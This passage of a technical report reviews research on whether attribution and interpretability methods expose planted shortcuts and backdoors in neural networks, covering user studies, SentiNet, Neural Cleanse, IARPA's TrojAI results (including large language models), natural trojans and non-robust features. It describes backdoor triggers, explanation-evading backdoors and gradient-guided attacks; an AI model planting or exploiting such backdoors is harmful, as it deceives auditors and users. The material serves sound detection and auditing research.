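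Zhou and colleagues made sure that a model could reach high accuracy only by using the planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. With $r = 0.5$, nothing in the original photograph predicts the new label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label was positive. A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$, which is 50% here. The chance of guessing 95% of the labels correctly in their 200-picture test sets is about $10^{-44}$.

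For text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented tokens into copies of film reviews and online comments, and made the labels of those copies depend only on the tokens. To check that models relied on the tokens, they tested the models on texts where only the tokens predicted the label. Models trained with the altered copies were at least 99.7% accurate, while the same kinds of model trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

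### When the evaluator knows where to look

Even when researchers already know which artefact a network relies on, how well explanations reveal it depends heavily on the kind of artefact. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, or pixel noise. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. These networks relied almost entirely on the artefact, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the region where the artefact could appear.

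None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP came closest, with 69% of the attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would put 40% there. The measure is strict because a watermark can be the brightest spot in a map and still get a low share of the attribution when faint scores on thousands of other pixels add up.

Strictness can't explain the other results, though. Networks relied more on the artefact as their accuracy rose during training, so the attribution to it should have risen too, but it clearly did so only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also gave more attribution to large watermarks than to small ones, although a network may use either equally, and auditors most need help with the ones that are hard to see. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, much as gradient × input missed the absent hospital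 tag.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) used a network that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added one of three artefacts to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. Their main measure is the share of the artefact's pixels that rank among the top 10% of pixels in the heat map. They calculated it only on images where adding the artefact flipped the prediction, and they did not penalise highlights elsewhere, because those might also be correct.

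SHAP was the best of the five post hoc methods. It did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the way SHAP divides an image into patches. A tag is small enough to fit inside one patch. Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions directly on its own heat maps, had the best balance across the three artefacts. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior", but their measures require the artefact's location as an input, and nobody in the study had to find it by looking. They write that experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

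Popular methods for explaining predictions on text can disagree completely. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, four methods explain the same prediction about a film review. One gives the word "eastwood" the highest score, two give it the lowest, and the fourth gives it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the model reacts to actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it does.

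Because the researchers planted the shortcut tokens themselves, they could tell which explanation method was right. They tested three types of shortcut: a single token that determines the label, a token that counts only if a second one is also present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines the label. The last two resemble a real shortcut in film reviews, where models pick up ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. Some popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well for BERT. The results also depended on settings that seem minor, such as the baseline for integrated gradients and whether the gradient is taken before or after the model converts its score to a probability.

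Some developers read a text model's attention weights, the numbers it uses to combine information from different words, instead of using attribution methods. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Networks trained on these reviews were over 97% accurate, which was possible only by using the articles. Across 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, compared with their 7.9% share of the words.

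### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

These experiments mostly test whether an explanation highlights a feature whose location the evaluator knows. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know the feature exists. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know it relies on hospital tags.

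They used three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis in X-rays of knees, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each they planted a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background in the images of one class. To confirm reliance, they defined a spurious score. Let $j$ be the class that goes with the signal, $x$ an image without the signal, and $x + c$ the same image with the signal added. The score is

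$$P\big[\, f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j \,\big],$$

the share of images not previously assigned to class $j$ that move there when the signal appears. This is an intervention test repeated over many images. They call a model spurious if the score is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared heat maps in three ways, again using SSIM:

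- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. It should be high.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and the normal model's maps of an image without the signal. If it is high, a user who has only ordinary images is unlikely to notice a problem.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of an image that contains the signal. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map. High values mean that the method would point to the signal even in a model that doesn't use it.

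Two of the four attribution methods tested have not yet been described in this report. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each rectified linear unit during the backward pass. The table gives the results for the tag, and each cell lists the numbers for bone age, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Method | Known signal | False alarm (against ideal map) | Cause for concern |
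|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues read SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, the methods mostly do highlight a tag when the image has one. The results for stripes were similar. For blur, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps hardly showed it. (A different table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone age, so the blur figures are less certain than they look. Zhou and colleagues also found attribution to blurring unreliable.)

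### False alarms

The first two columns of the table use the same ideal map, so the difference between them measures how well a method distinguishes a model that uses the tag from one that doesn't. The differences range from 0.01 to 0.21 on the X-rays and from −0.05 to 0.07 on the dog pictures. The negative value is for the plain gradient, whose map for the normal model looked more like one that highlights only the tag than its map for the spurious model did.

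I would not want to overread two-digit similarity scores, and neither should an auditor, but the pattern fits other evidence.

Guided backpropagation has the highest known-signal scores in the table, but Sun and colleagues found that it scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact. Both results make sense if the method highlights anything with sharp edges, because it would then highlight every tag, including those the network does not rely on.

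Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested for false alarms differently, by comparing models trained on different data. We rarely know exactly how important a feature is to a model, but changing how often the feature occurs in the training data can make it matter more to one model than to another. A sound method should give the feature a higher score in the model where it matters more. Of the seven methods they tested, some were more likely than others to give it a higher score in the model where it mattered less.

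### Weak similarity and the unknown signal

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern column that attribution methods give no sign of a tag or stripe the user doesn't know about. The scores don't fit this conclusion well. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, produces similar maps for the spurious and normal models. The other three methods score between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. Taken literally, those scores mean the spurious model's maps look quite different from the normal model's, even on images without a tag.

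That difference may have nothing to do with the tag. Two normal networks trained from different random weights may also produce maps that differ this much. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have compared normal models with each other, but their tables don't include that comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether a score of 0.35 reflects a visible warning or ordinary variation between models.

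The measure also has a practical problem. The engineer with the knee network has only one model, so she can't compare its maps with those of a clean version. A difference between the two would help her only if her model's maps looked wrong on their own. The conclusion may well be right, but the cause-for-concern scores support it only weakly.

The other two kinds of explanation fail because the user has to suspect a particular shortcut before they can test for it. For TCAV, a radiologist labelled images of six parts of the hand and wrist that doctors use to judge bone age. With only these six concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the spurious and the normal model. When the team added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the spurious model relied on it, but it struggled to detect reliance on blur even when blur was added. TCAV did raise fewer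 false alarms than the heat maps.

A method called ACE tries to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and treating groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

For influence functions, the user has to pick a test image that contains the signal and then notice that the most influential training images contain it too. A common quality check for such rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. This number went up in the spurious models, so someone relying on the check would have had more confidence in the defective model.

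### What users concluded

Both of the studies led by Adebayo also tested people. In the 2020 one, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company selling an animal classifier, and rated whether they would recommend it from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

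The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and used the same scale for a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings, with asterisks on the results that the paper marks as statistically significant:

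| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned and had TCAV rejected the spurious model. The paper emphasises this result, which is the best evidence for its title. But the explanations also had some effect on participants who had not been warned. Without explanations, they gave both models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they gave the spurious model a 3, the middle of the scale, so they had doubts but were not ready to reject it. Influence functions led to a median of 3 in every condition, so they lowered trust in the sound model as much as in the spurious one.

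Participants in 2020 rated the spurious model lower, perhaps because its shortcut filled the whole background and people easily notice something odd about a map that doesn't highlight the dog. Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, and a participant can give a low rating without naming the shortcut.

### Information that people cannot see

In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that SSIM values are hard to interpret and can't be compared with scores for other kinds of explanation. To show this, they made two sets of artificial heat maps for a simple task with a planted stripe. The ideal set highlighted the stripe for the spurious model and the shape for the normal one, while the random set was pure noise. The ideal and random sets scored 1.000 and 0.965 respectively on the known-signal measure,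 and 0.991 and 0.996 on the cause-for-concern measure.

These figures are surprising because Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images have an SSIM close to 0. The discrepancy might come from a difference in how the two teams scaled their maps, since SSIM includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and these push the result towards 1 when both images are faint. If so, an SSIM of 0.3 can't be read as "weak" in every experiment.

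Cardozo and colleagues replaced the user with a second model. For each planted artefact they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different random weights. A classifier then learned to tell, from a single explanation, which kind of network had produced it. They trained it on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30. If such a classifier is nearly perfect for its task, its average error in bits is about

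$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so the Explainer Divergence Score is simply their accuracy, and 0.5 is chance. On this score the random heat maps got 0.512 and the ideal ones 0.823.

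They then tested real methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes. The three numbers in each cell are for a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Method | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.799, 0.831, 0.717 | 1.00, 0.996, 0.987 |
| Influential training examples | 0.887, 0.881, 0.795 | 0.675, 0.867, 0.703 |
| Concept extraction | 0.715, 0.707, 0.744 | 0.595, 0.720, 0.569 |

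Every score is above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate using heat maps of artefact-free images from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

This supplies the control missing from the cause-for-concern measure. Because the classifier had to recognise networks it had never seen, it can't have relied on random differences between individual networks, so the maps of spurious and normal models must differ systematically, at least on these simple images. Users may still not benefit, since the finding that a trained program can recognise the problem is compatible with the other paper's finding that people rarely do.

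The reply also uses "unknown" in a weaker sense. The classifier was given no description of the artefact, but it was trained on 140 networks labelled spurious or normal, all with the same artefact as the test networks. An auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for. The result would be more convincing if a classifier trained on squares and stripes could recognise a network that relied on blur.

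The accuracies would also be less impressive in practice than on an even split. Suppose one model in ten relies on a shortcut and the classifier is right 80% of the time, both for models that rely on one and for models that don't. Of 100 models, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 18. An auditor could do better by combining the classifier's verdicts on many images from the same model, as long as its errors varied between images.

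### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with people tend not to test whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user does not know about. The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, tested whether people can pick out a bad concept after a warning, a condition in which TCAV had already worked in 2022. Participants looked at the concepts used by two image classifiers designed to be readable and marked the ones that seemed irrelevant. The researchers had told them in the instructions that such models learn shortcuts, with the wolf and the snow as the example. For one of the classifiers, the researchers had also added possibly spurious concepts to the list.

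In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees pairs of pictures, an original and an altered version, and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data or discard it. A control "teacher" decides at random, which separates the benefit of the feedback from the benefit of having more pictures. This comparison measures whether feedback repairs the model, not whether the pictures reveal a shortcut the person did not know about. In most of the experiments, the teacher is another network instead of a person. That network was trained on data without the planted correlation, so the knowledge of what is spurious comes from outside the explanations.

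The audio pipeline of Bolaños and colleagues comes closer to the unknown-signal case because it worked without a list of suspected shortcuts. But four learned shortcuts are too few to estimate a detection rate, and most of the sounds were distinct events, which are more like a tag than a blurred background. The 200-participant study remains the most direct evidence on people who have not been warned.

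## Can explanations expose backdoors and features an attacker could exploit?

An attribution can't highlight a backdoor's trigger unless the trigger is in the input, and someone who tests the model on clean data will almost certainly never see it. Hospital tags are easier to catch because they appear on ordinary scans, so a doctor who keeps using the X-ray model will eventually see one.

Many researchers call a backdoor a trojan. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that any explanation method that works from a data set can only describe how the model handles features that the data contain. A user who already has pictures on which the model fails may learn just as much by studying those failures directly.

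A defender can instead inspect inputs while the model is in use, hoping to catch one with the trigger, or search for a trigger without having seen one.

### Inspecting a suspicious input

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, rely on two properties of many practical triggers: they are small, and they change the prediction on almost any picture. SentiNet checks each incoming image in five steps:

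1. It cuts the image into segments, runs the model on each, and notes the two classes, apart from the predicted one, in which the model has most confidence.
2. It computes a Grad-CAM heat map for the predicted class and keeps the area above 15% of the maximum. To get narrower candidates, it subtracts the areas that matter for the two other classes. If someone has put a trigger on a photograph of a face, the first map may cover both, and the subtraction should leave only the trigger.
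3. It pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them the model now assigns to the predicted class.
4. It fills the region with random noise, pastes it again, and records the model's confidence. A large region can change predictions just by covering the object, and in that case the noise will lower the confidence too.
5. It compares both numbers with those for clean images and flags the input if they lie well outside the usual range.

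When a face-recognition network had a backdoor, 368 of 400 photographs with the trigger fooled it, and SentiNet flagged 365 of those 368. On a road-sign detector whose trigger was a yellow flower, SentiNet flagged 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the detector's coarser heat maps. SentiNet also flagged 333 of 338 successful adversarial-patch attacks on a network without a backdoor.

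The heat map only supplies candidate regions here. The decision depends on an intervention test, which pastes those regions onto other pictures. *Februus* (2019) relies more on finding the right region, because it removes the suspected trigger and restores the picture before the model classifies it. In tests on four data sets, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to nearly 0%.

Both systems work only if they can find the trigger. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested how well seven attribution methods do this, using 36 image networks with backdoors. They stamped a trigger onto an image $x$ by computing

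$$x' = (1 - M) \cdot x + M \cdot \Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ holds the trigger's pixels and the mask $M$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. They drew a box around the most salient region of each heat map and divided the area it shared with the trigger by the total area the two covered. Then they put the original pixels back inside the box and checked whether the model returned to the correct class.

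No method was best in every case. On the VGG-16 network, with a grey square in the corner as the trigger, Grad-CAM restored the correct class for 63% of images when the square was smallest, but for only 13% and 24% at the two larger sizes. It had highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, so the rest stayed in place. On ResNet-50, it restored the correct class for at least 92% of images with triggers in the same corner.

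Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger, but their own figures are less favourable. In the 18 networks with a single target class, LIME's overlap with the trigger averaged between 0.31 and 0.57, and replacing the area it boxed with the original pixels restored the correct class for 60 to 98% of images. The restoration measure also rewards boxes that are too large, since a box around the entire picture would bring back the original. A real defender doesn't have the original pixels and has to guess what was behind the trigger.

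Grad-CAM had poor results on VGG-16, but SentiNet succeeded with the same type of network. These results could both hold if a fragment of the trigger is often enough to change predictions when SentiNet pastes it onto other images, whereas a system that removes the trigger has to find nearly all of it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the few pixels left after a near-perfect detection still caused the wrong prediction.

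Casper and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 attribution methods on two networks. They correlated each heat map, pixel by pixel, with an ideal map of the trigger, and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which outlines sharp edges in a picture without using the model. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the picture at a time and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion can be unreliable too. In Lin's tests, its overlap fell to about 0.1 for large triggers at random positions on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

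Attackers can also target the heat map. Chou and colleagues found that noise spread over a whole picture can make Grad-CAM produce almost any map. When they confined the noise to the patch, they could not move the highlighted area away from it, and shrinking the highlighted area made the patch less effective. An attacker who controls training has more freedom. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained models with backdoors that keep the explanation looking normal.

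### Reconstructing a trigger nobody has seen

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the model and some clean inputs. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains the idea behind it: a trigger carries pictures of any class across to the target class, so the change needed to get there should be unusually small. For each class $t$, the program therefore looks for the smallest pattern that sends clean pictures to $t$:

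$$\min_{M,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f((1 - M)\cdot x + M \cdot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 .$$

The stamping formula is the same as before, except that the program now has to find the mask and pattern itself. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns the stamped picture to class $t$. The second term adds up the mask values, which can be between 0 and 1, so it penalises large patterns. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The program starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and improves them step by step using the gradient.

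Every class yields some pattern, because a large enough picture of a goose will turn anything into a goose. What counts is whether one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Let $L_t$ be the size of the final mask for class $t$, $L_{\min}$ the smallest of these sizes, and $\tilde{L}$ their median. The anomaly index is

$$A = \frac{\lvert L_{\min} - \tilde{L} \rvert}{1.48 \times \operatorname{median}_t \lvert L_t - \tilde{L} \rvert} .$$

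The denominator measures how far the sizes typically lie from their median, and the factor 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose seven classes need masks of sizes 30, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100, the typical distance from it is 20, and the smallest mask is 70 below it, so $A = 70 / (1.48 \times 20) \approx 2.4$. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) gives 2 as the usual cut-off, so the program would report a backdoor leading to the first class. The paper calls the choice of cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Its experiments repeat each search three times from different starting points, because a search can get stuck on a pattern that is larger than necessary.

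Unlike a heat map, which explains one prediction, the recovered pattern supports a claim about the whole model, namely that adding the pattern to almost any picture will produce class $t$. Anyone can check this by pasting the pattern onto new pictures. If it works there, the claim is faithful to the model, even if the pattern looks like coloured static. However, the search returns the smallest pattern it can find, which may be a fragment of the attacker's trigger or something else the model reacts to. A small pattern also doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

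### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested such methods in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies received finished models and had to judge which contained backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in these competitions. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is faster but gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, whereas a recovered trigger is evidence that others can test.

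Searching every class separately is slow when there are many classes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts therefore wrote a program that spends most of its time on the classes whose patterns are small or shrinking fast. The program reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse.

Text needed a different kind of search because gradients guide small adjustments, which are possible for a pixel's brightness but not for a word. The Purdue team replaced the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of all the entries in the model's vocabulary, about 30,000 for BERT, and let the program adjust the weights. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the weights concentrate on a single entry. If it is low from the start, the search tends to get stuck on words that don't work as triggers. Lowering it gradually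 lets the search begin with mixtures of many words and end with a single one.

Each result below is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures show the best result in each of the 17 rounds that the report lists under trigger reconstruction.

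| Type of model | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Text classification and question answering | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Agents in a simulated world | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

An auditor with a single model shouldn't expect to match these numbers. The teams had collections of models they knew to be clean or backdoored, and they trained some detectors on them. The accuracy of one image detector, from the research institute SRI, rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of such models. The perfect score for large language models also seems to conflict with the report's summary, which calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

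Reese and colleagues write that the search assumes one small, consistent trigger and can fail if several triggers lead to the same class or if the trigger resembles normal data. A backdoor may also require two triggers at once, such as a patch in a picture and a word in the question about it. SRI's program searched for both together and raised the AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. An attacker who controls the training can also make the trigger harder for a gradient search to find.

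The two perfect scores for agents came from SRI's detector, which computed gradients on clean observations instead of reconstructing a trigger. The gradients measured how small changes in what the agent saw would affect its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. The agents moved through a simulated world that contained lava. In one example, a clean agent had negative attributions that kept it from walking into the lava, and a backdoored agent in the same situation had none. A detector developed on one set of worlds reached an AUC of 0.98 on another without adjustment.

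A backdoor can therefore leave traces in explanations of inputs that don't contain its trigger. Using these traces reliably required a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored agents. Cardozo and colleagues needed a similar collection of labelled networks to detect planted shortcuts from heat maps of artefact-free images.

### Can people recognise what the search finds?

A detector only has to signal that a model has a backdoor, but someone who wants to spot the trigger in the real world, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, needs to recognise it in the recovered pattern.

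Casper and colleagues tested this with 12 backdoors in one image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley or a strawberry, and four were styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole picture. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, that already appeared in some photographs, and the team relabelled those photographs. The patches and styles changed at least 82% of predictions, and the objects changed between 31% and 43%.

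The team compared nine methods that create images from scratch, including several kinds of feature visualisation, and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from the images. Each group of 100 saw the images from one method, or from all nine together, and chose from eight possible triggers. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method helped people to recognise the styles.

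TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, was one of the least successful methods. Methods from this family can help a program detect a backdoor, but people could make little sense of TABOR's images. Methods that build patches with an image generator did better, probably because the generator tends to produce shapes that occur in photographs.

The task was in some ways easier than a real audit, because the correct answer was always among the eight options and the methods were given the class that the backdoor led to. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find.

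*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that invited others to improve on the earlier results. One entry, an improved patch generator, beat the record of 49%. Five entries also tried to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Fifteen of their 20 guesses were right, and two entries identified all four triggers. The methods still could not identify style triggers.

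One of the two successful entries was *TextCAVs* (2024), a variant of TCAV that doesn't require pictures of each concept. It trains a simple conversion from CLIP, a model that represents words and images in the same way, to the activations of the network under test. A word alone then gives the direction for a concept, so it is easy to test a long list of words, which a language model can supply. To narrow the list, the method keeps concepts that affect the suspect network much more than a clean network trained on the same data. This works for ImageNet, where clean networks are freely available, but not for someone who has only the suspect network.

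### Weak points that nobody planted

A search for small patterns will also find weaknesses that arose by accident. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI.

The Purdue team wrote a program, Ex-Ray, to distinguish injected backdoors from natural patterns. It searches clean pictures of two classes for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the classes, also swap the predictions. These neurons represent what normally distinguishes the classes. If a recovered pattern affects largely the same neurons, the program classifies it as natural. In the researchers' example, two men differ only in their noses, so a patch resembling one man's nose would be a natural trigger. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

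An attacker may not need to plant a backdoor, because a natural trigger works without any access to the training. Casper and colleagues searched for such triggers in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Their program first computes artificial patches that push pictures towards a chosen class. It then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations in the network, and tests the best ones by pasting them into other pictures. They found that adding a cat to a picture of a photocopier can make the classifier label it a printer, and that adding small children to a picture of a bicycle built for two can make it label the bicycle a tricycle. The second result is a familiar kind of shortcut, because children often appear with tricycles in the training photographs. Other results are harder to explain, such as red cars that lead to the label "fiddler crab".

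These attacks worked mainly between classes that the network already confuses. For 5,000 such pairs, 3,451 of the 50,000 selected images (6.9%) fooled the classifier in at least half of the pictures they were pasted into. Pasting in a piece of the target class itself reached that threshold in 10.4% of cases. When the team tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, only one of 1,000 images reached it.

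In text models, an ordinary attribution can directly reveal a weakness because it highlights words that people can read. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients on a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for a number, but the model also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Mudrakarta and colleagues turned this kind of finding into a method of attack in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018). They measured how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer, using an empty question as the baseline. If a word such as "the" has a high score, an attacker can change the answer by altering that word, which barely affects the question's meaning. If an important word has a low score, replacing it changes the question's meaning but not the model's answer.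 They confirmed that changing high-scoring words altered the model's answers and changing low-scoring words did not. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applies the idea to models that answer blind people's questions about photographs, adding high-scoring but nearly meaningless words to the questions by hand until the models failed.

### Features that people cannot see

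Everyone can read the word "charles", but image classifiers also use features that nobody notices. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied these in 2019 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $g$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, $E[y \cdot g(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst possible small change to each input:

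$$E\Big[\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} y \cdot g(x + \delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a change too small to see can make it predict the wrong one.

To show that such features exist in ordinary data, the team took training pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and chose a random class for each. They altered each picture very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to the random class, then gave it that label. To a person, the pictures look badly mislabelled, and a cat may be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63% of normal test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training pictures had no connection to their labels, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes. The same patterns must also predict the class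 in unaltered photographs.

Test accuracy can't expose this kind of reliance, since non-robust features improve accuracy. A heat map doesn't help much either. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and each weight is +0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker moves every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 1.5$, which could easily decide a prediction. Each value accounts for only 1/150,528 of that change, so a heat map of the size of each contribution would be an even grey, which is faithful to the model but uninformative.

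A non-robust feature may also be concentrated on the object, such as fine patterns in a dog's fur. The heat map then highlights the dog, and people will assume that the model recognises dogs as they do, by their ears and snouts. The map correctly shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. Feature synthesis has a related problem. Casper and colleagues warn that an artificial patch with a recognisable shape may work because of some hidden pattern in it, which is one reason they then tested natural images.

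The gradient is more useful to an attacker than to an auditor. An auditor who plots it often sees only noise, but an attacker doesn't need to understand the pattern. The attacker can use the gradient's sign at each pixel to decide whether to make that pixel slightly brighter or darker.

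## What do explanations of language models reveal?

Heat maps do not establish what evidence a model uses. To find out, some researchers who study language models split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can name, and others read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

### Splitting activations into readable features

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A single number in such a list, a neuron, rarely has one meaning, because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites the activations in terms that people can read more easily. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

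$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(h).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, each $v_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, $f_i(h)$ is the strength of that direction in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The remainder $\epsilon(h)$ is the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the remainder and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. This autoencoder has 64 times as many directions as $h$ has entries, but only a few are active at once.

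Researchers call each direction a feature, although it lies inside the model and isn't part of the input, as a word or pixel is. They interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Online workers rated these features as clearly easier to interpret than neurons.

Marks and colleagues also measured how much of the model's behaviour a chosen set $C$ of features accounts for. They fixed everything outside the set at its average value and computed

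$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form in a grammar task, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. A value of 1 means that the set does as well as the full model. Fewer than 100 features and remainder terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

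The remainders made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, but performance dropped severely when the team removed those on the model's main pathway. The model therefore depends partly on information that nobody can interpret.

### Switching off gender in a profession classifier

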